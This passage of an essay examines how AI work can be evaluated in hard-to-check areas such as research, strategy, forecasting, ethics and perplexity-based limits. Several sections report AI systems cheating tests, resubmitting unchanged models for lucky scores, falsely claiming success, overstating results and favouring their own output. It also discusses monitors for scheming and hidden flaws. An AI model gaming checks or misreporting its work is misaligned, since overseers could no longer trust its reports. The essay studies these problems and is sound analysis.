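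Research budgets will determine how many of an agent's ideas anyone tests. If an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses and a laboratory can test 20, the scientists get results only for the 20 that somebody thought worth testing and learn little about the other 980. DeepMind and other companies are building automated laboratories, but according to the essay, these suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow.

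AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy showed biologists where an experiment was most needed. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, wants research agents to give similar estimates. According to the essay, nobody has yet worked out how to do this for open-ended reasoning. There is no archive of hypotheses to test such estimates against, as there is for protein structures.

Evaluation can be hard even in mathematics. Thang Luong, who led the work on DeepMind's proof-writing system Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than mathematicians can review them. In a February 2026 challenge, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week.

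### Does skill carry over?

These studies also offer evidence on whether skill at checkable tasks transfers to tasks that are hard to check. Hong and colleagues found the models stronger at coding and data analysis and weaker at tasks that required judgement, as Wei's "jagged edge" would predict. But the open-ended tasks may be harder, or may need more knowledge of how Epoch works. Models can also fall short on tasks with a clear score. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best model wins only 20 per cent of runs at the hardest level of the strategy game Slay the Spire, while top human players win about 85 per cent.

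Epoch's InnovationEval is a cleaner test because it gives agents an open-ended problem with a measurable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to invent a better way of training AI models, without access to a recent human paper that had succeeded. Their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human paper's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is evidence against strong transfer to research so far, although it covers only one paper and a few recent models. The agents also tended to overstate their results.

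Some researchers think that such results hide steady progress. If a task has many parts and people only ask whether the whole result is usable, a model can improve for years without a visible change. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of meeting all 14 rises from about 0.006% to only 4.4%. At 99%, it is about 87%.

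| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met, out of 14 | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

A user who accepts only complete work would see almost no change while the model improved from 50 to 80 per cent, and then what looked like a sudden leap.

In 2026 an AI safety researcher tested this idea by giving 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, a real task with 14 requirements. The models had to write the software for a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate which handwritten digit an image shows. One program argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns choosing the only six pixels a judge sees. GPT-3 got lost in the first part, GPT-4 Turbo left blanks in place of the difficult code, and o3 produced programs that looked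 right but contained subtle errors. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

The argument is persuasive about how people misjudge the speed of progress. It also fits Epoch's results, in which models can meet 65 per cent of the requirements and still complete none of the tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

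This result gives weaker support to the idea that skill has spread to tasks that nobody can check. The researcher could write the 14 requirements because the experiment was published in 2018, and the later models may have learned from published accounts of it. A new research idea has no such list. The list mattered because some failures were easy to miss. In a few programs, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two debaters cooperate. Those programs would still have run and reported results, and a judge who didn't know what to look for could have accepted them.

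### What hand grading costs, and how long it can last

These studies give some reason for optimism about evaluation. Maintainers rejected patches that had passed every test, and Epoch's staff noticed that an "important finding" was a badly chosen setting. They found these problems by reading the work carefully, without the equivalent of a final score in Go. This suggests that work in many fields outside the record is harder to check, but not impossible.

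However, in every case the judges were at least as good at the task as the AI they judged. We would expect the same results if judgement failed once AI surpassed the judges, so these studies do little to show whether it does. They do count against the suggestion that evaluation must be accurate because AI improves only where people can check it. The models have become much more useful for open-ended work, even though an automatic score was a poor measure of that usefulness.

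Careful grading also takes a lot of work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the coding benchmark FrontierCode in his newsletter (*Import AI 461*). Twenty open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks so that the benchmark would test whether code was good enough to merge. That is over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest tasks. Clark predicted that some system would pass 70 per cent by June 2027, and soon afterwards Claude Fable reached about 30 per cent.

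Other projects have achieved realism in the same way. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) used complete projects from freelance platforms, ranging from architecture to game development. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that a panel of 40 judges found only 2.5 per cent of the best agent's work acceptable to a reasonable client. That figure is over a year old. Updating it means giving new models the projects and assembling judges again, whereas a maths test with an answer key costs almost nothing to mark.

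Longer tasks make this worse. METR estimates a model's ability partly from how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete, so someone must time or estimate the human work. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a task takes an expert a month, each human comparison costs a month's pay, and a newer model may come out before the expert finishes.

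Hand grading also has a ceiling. Epoch's scale ends at 100 per cent, where a model does a task as well as an employee should, so two models that both reach it would tie even if one were far better. The protein contest reached a similar limit once most predictions were as accurate as the laboratory structures. Laboratories can in principle raise that limit by making better measurements. Epoch would need graders who can recognise research planning that is better than its own, and it is not clear how anyone would pick them.

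AI could reduce the cost by doing some of the grading. OpenAI says that flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to detect as models improve. Finding broken tests suits AI because a programmer can confirm a fault once the model has pointed to it. A model's choice between two research reports is harder to check. In Epoch's November study, the models preferred their own output to better human work, and Epoch knew this only because its staff had graded both.

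## Can strategic and value-laden work be given reliable measures?

Protein structure prediction became easy to score only after John Moult and his colleagues built CASP, so a field can become easier to measure. If people could build equally good measures for strategy, policy and ethics, evaluation might keep pace with AI even though the record of superhuman AI comes almost entirely from fields that were easy to score. Whether they can depends on why a particular task is hard to check, because funding removes some obstacles but does little about others.

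### Five reasons a check can be hard

| What makes the check hard | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Whether a proposed drug works in liver cells | Money and laboratory time |
| Delay | Whether a forecast about 2040 is right | Many forecasts about nearer dates |
| No view of the alternative | Whether sanctions shortened a war | Many similar cases, preferably chosen by lottery |
| Disagreement about the aim | Whether a pension plan is fair to the young | Agreement on what is fair, which no measurement supplies |
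| Someone trying to fool the judge | Whether an AI has hidden a flaw in a program | More searching, though this never proves that nothing is hidden |

Many tasks have several of these problems. A twenty-year pension plan has at least three, since its results come late, nobody will see how the country would have done under another plan, and people disagree about what pensions are for.

*Benchmarking Real Work* similarly distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals but success that is hard to establish. It argues that existing evaluations contain too few of either kind, although long software projects contain many of both. If that is right, the tests researchers use to track AI have the same bias as the record.

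Cost is the easiest obstacle to deal with. Epoch AI's *are ai benchmarks doomed* gives the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023. Its makers paid experts to review every question and try questions from other fields, so they could check whether, for example, physicists could answer the chemistry questions. AI models took about two years to reach the top of the scale, a long time for a benchmark.

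A task can also look uncheckable because every attempt at it is bad. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports how 12 OpenAI models tried to program the debate experiment with 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far from working that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have seemed impossible to verify. A check became practical as the models improved.

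### Ten thousand hands of poker

Strategy can be easy to measure. Poker players bluff, hide their cards and guess at one another's intentions, yet researchers have shown that a program plays better than professionals. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, and in 2019 they tested it at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days, always against five professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker.

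Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. The standard error, which indicates how far luck might have moved that average, was 0.025. Multiplying it by √10,000 gives the typical swing on a single hand, 2.5 big blinds, about 50 times the average win. If 0.048 was Pluribus's true advantage, its chance of being ahead would grow with the number of hands played.

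| Hands played | Expected winnings, in big blinds | Typical swing from luck | Chance that Pluribus is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 25 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 79 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 250 | 97% |

Brown and Sandholm had already removed much of the luck from Pluribus's results. When it received very strong cards, for example, they subtracted a baseline amount from its winnings. They estimated that such corrections were equivalent to playing about ten times as many hands.

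A government deciding whether to go to war makes that decision once, which is like playing a single hand of poker. If an AI adviser were better than the cabinet by the same margin as the poker program Pluribus was better than the professionals, and everyone agreed how to score the outcome, the adviser would come out ahead about 51 per cent of the time, so the cabinet could learn almost nothing from one good or bad result.

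Poker has known odds for every deal, so Brown and Sandholm could correct for luck when they measured their AI's play. If a country follows an AI's advice and avoids a recession, nobody can see what would have happened without the advice, so nobody knows how much the advice helped.

Governments can create a comparison for some decisions. A ministry that wants to know whether an AI's job-training scheme beats its own can randomly assign each scheme to 100 towns and compare employment two years later. This makes the policy question more like poker, which has many hands and an agreed score. But it works only for policies that a government can try in many places at once, which excludes decisions such as whether to go to war.

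Simulated crises could be run as many times as anyone wanted, but an AI that won 10,000 of them would mainly have shown that it understands the simulator. In Go the simulator is the game itself, whereas a simulated government behaves according to its programmers' assumptions about governments, or those learned by the model playing it.

### Answers that arrive late

Forecasts are the most promising part of strategic work to measure, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. A government could ask an AI and a committee for the probabilities of the same events and compare their Brier scores, the measure that weather researchers used for forecasts of record heat.

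Suppose each event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the AI forecasts 70 per cent while the committee forecasts 60. The AI's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average. On a single question, its score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The AI's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, since (2 × 0.092/0.01)² ≈ 340. A ministry that faced ten such questions a year would need about 34 years to collect that many.

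Anyone who wants to measure an AI system's long-range judgement could get an answer sooner by asking it hundreds of smaller questions, such as what prices will be next month or how a vote will go. This would give a good measure of short-range forecasting, but nobody can say how good a proxy that is for long-range judgement without long-range results to compare it with.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest testing an AI on finished research projects, which can avoid some of the wait for results. But if the AI found a better approach than the scientists did, graders would struggle to give it credit, because the records show only the results of the scientists' approach.

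A forecast of what will happen is also easier to check than a forecast of what would happen under each of two policies. Once the government has picked one policy, only the forecast for that one can be tested. An adviser could be well calibrated on everything that happened and wrong about what would have happened under every policy the government rejected.

### What people approve and what is right

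When the question is what people like, their judgement can be the ground truth. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes such cases from those where the ground truth lies in the world. Whether a joke is funny is a question of the first kind, and whether a bridge will hold is one of the second. If an AI wrote funnier jokes than any comedian, audiences would laugh more, and anyone could count the laughs. So "subjective" work is not always hard to measure. Bowkis and colleagues likewise count writing among the tasks that lack a precise standard but that people can judge reliably.

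Using approval to measure something in the world causes problems. Suppose an AI answers 100 difficult questions about economic policy, 80 of them correctly. The judges approve every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The developers then train the AI to win approval, and it learns which kinds of mistake the judges miss.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
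| Right and approved | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong but approved | 5 | 18 |
| Wrong and rejected | 15 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 85% | 98% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 94% | 82% |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the approval rate has risen by 13 points although the AI is no better at economics than before, and an approved answer is now three times as likely to be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same mechanism to operate in AI research. Training on human feedback removes only the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest.

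Persuasion is even easier to score. Researchers ask people how strongly they believe a claim, show them an argument and ask again, and the average change is the score. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, and its result is hard to dispute, so persuasion is measurable and an AI could enter the record as a superhuman persuader. But an argument that moves readers ten points towards a falsehood scores the same as one that moves them ten points towards the truth. Researchers can find out whether an AI's arguments favour the truth only by testing claims whose truth they already know, which excludes claims such as "the state should cap rents".

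People often decide later that they were wrong about what they wanted, which suggests that value judgements can be mistaken even though no instrument measures fairness. The discussion of *my ai model delta compared to christiano* describes an AI that gives a buyer what looks like a mathematical proof that one particular fridge is the best for him by his own long-term values. The proof checker Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The buyer would have to confirm the assumptions himself, and he can't, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

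Some philosophers hold that moral claims have no truth beyond what people would endorse after enough thought. On that view, approval is the right kind of evidence for ethics, but a rating given in thirty seconds is still a proxy for the opinion a person would reach after years of reflection. A system trained on quick ratings could drift from that opinion as easily as from the facts of economics.

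### Ten alignment failures with a score

Leike's answer to fuzzy tasks was to make more of the work measurable. Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is the best example of how far that can go. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would make small AI models behave better.

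For each failure, the researchers chose three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises little progress on any one of them. Closing 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

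Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the earlier results, wrote a short paper describing its next method before testing it, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Another copy of Claude read the code first and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

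| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal and neglects what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions smuggled into its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
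| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

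When a system makes about 150 attempts to improve a score, some will succeed by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only through noise, the best would still look more than two and a half standard deviations better than the average. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the winners on material that the agents had not optimised against.

The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that stages scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, which they had not used to choose the methods. The treated models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass their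 own tests. However, when agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

The comparison with people is less secure. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The AI's figure is also the best of many noisy ones, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

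The researchers confirmed that Claude also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, it resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. One resubmission, of a method that was already good, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65 per cent of the gap on the Petri audits, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is promising for using current models to align stronger ones, but both figures cover only the same ten failures.

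### Deciding what the scores mean

Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because benchmarks, rather than fallible human judgments, determine whether a fix works. That is true within the experiment, though AI models grade some of the benchmarks. But people first had to judge that the benchmarks measure deception or power seeking, and afterwards they have to judge what the scores imply about a more capable model in real-world use.

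Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that judgements of this second sort are where automated research will go wrong. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judges all make the same mistake, so asking more of them doesn't help. Their main example is assessing whether the next AI model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers can't let a dangerous model loose to find out, so they have to infer the answer from proxies.

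Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that experts can be wrong as a group. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, though there was little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct the error because they could test their hypotheses. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in psychology and could come too late in AI safety.

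They also expect AI to make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for hidden aims, which would alert the model being tested. Some models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of cases. Reviewers can currently catch many such errors, partly because they can check reports on coding tasks against tests.

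One remedy is to train an AI on a related task that can be checked. For example, it could practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope of learning to design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the tests it starts from. Another remedy is to split a hard question into easier ones and have people judge those, perhaps with AI systems arguing on either side. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a model deliberately made to misbehave reveals about the next real model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

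This argument is stronger for the final safety judgement than for alignment research in general. It rests on historical analogy and reasoning about training, not on measurements of how often reviewers miss important errors. Chen and colleagues made ten problems measurable, with each AI agent costing about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But they point out that some failures have no benchmark for an agent to optimise, because the failures are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Even if a model passes all ten tests, someone must still decide whether any other failure matters.

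### A number for outthinking people

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over a measure of how capable an AI is compared with people, one of the most open-ended qualities to measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which suggested that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

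A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

so that lower numbers mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Loss is the same thing as log-perplexity, and people in this debate use the words interchangeably.

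According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

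The measure gives one number, needs no human judges and has no list of questions for models to exhaust. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also show changes that a saturated benchmark would hide. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

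The measurements may be less tidy than the graph. The test text was a small amount of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a worry that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer, harder guesses, so its average loss per token can change even when its ability hasn't.

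A deeper problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that developers then use to teach it to solve problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, praises loss as a research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples, in which an index combines results on many benchmarks.

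| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their perplexity barely changed, so a limit on perplexity would not have prevented any of that progress.

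Kaplan's other objections are that, if the number became a limit, developers could shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test, and would have a reason to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Most measurement failures in the record came from systems that looked better than they were. A limit on measured performance creates the opposite incentive, because a company that wants to build a stronger model needs it to look worse, which is very easy to arrange. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one token in 100 contained a Z and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.2, more than the difference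 between GPT-4 and the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics.

Larsen and colleagues still think that a limit, as one measure among several, would be better than nothing and less open to abuse than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Pachocki had conceded that companies' figures are hard to compare, that the number isn't tied to evaluations anyone can act on, that it misses progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest value it could reach. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan also wants several measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions and how companies divide their computing power.

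Everyone in this dispute accepts that perplexity measures text prediction accurately. But the scale has no marked human level, so a perplexity score alone cannot establish that a model is more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Researchers can match abilities to scores only afterwards, by testing each model on tasks they know how to judge, so they still depend on the kind of tasks that perplexity was supposed to let them avoid.

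### Taking a pension plan apart

People could measure much of the twenty-year pension plan by scoring its parts separately. Some of these are forecasts of births, deaths, wages and investment returns. An AI can make the same kind of forecast for many countries over the next few years, and a ministry could have a useful record of its accuracy within a decade. That record would not guarantee accuracy twenty years out, but it would be much better evidence than an impression of how sensible the plan sounds.

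Another part is about behaviour, such as how many people would keep working if they could draw a larger pension later. A government can test this by offering the larger pension to people picked by lottery. Checking the plan's arithmetic and its fit with existing law mainly takes money and expert time. Much of the strategic work that companies and governments do resembles these parts, including pricing, recruitment, medical guidelines and the allocation of research grants. Reliable measures for such work are plausible because the decisions recur in large numbers.

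Judging the whole plan is harder than scoring its parts. If the birth-rate forecast is wrong, the estimates of cost, tax and investment may all be wrong in the same direction, so ten good scores may be no better evidence than one. A ministry can test the whole plan against bad scenarios, but only those somebody has thought of. If the AI has its own reasons to want the plan adopted, the ministry also has to look for something hidden, and finding nothing would not prove that nothing is there, just as software may still have security holes that the company hasn't found.

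An AI might have a wiser answer than anyone alive to the question of how much the young should pay to support the old. Pollsters could measure very precisely how many people approved of its proposal, but the polls wouldn't distinguish an AI that found the arrangement most people approve of from one that talked them into approving another.
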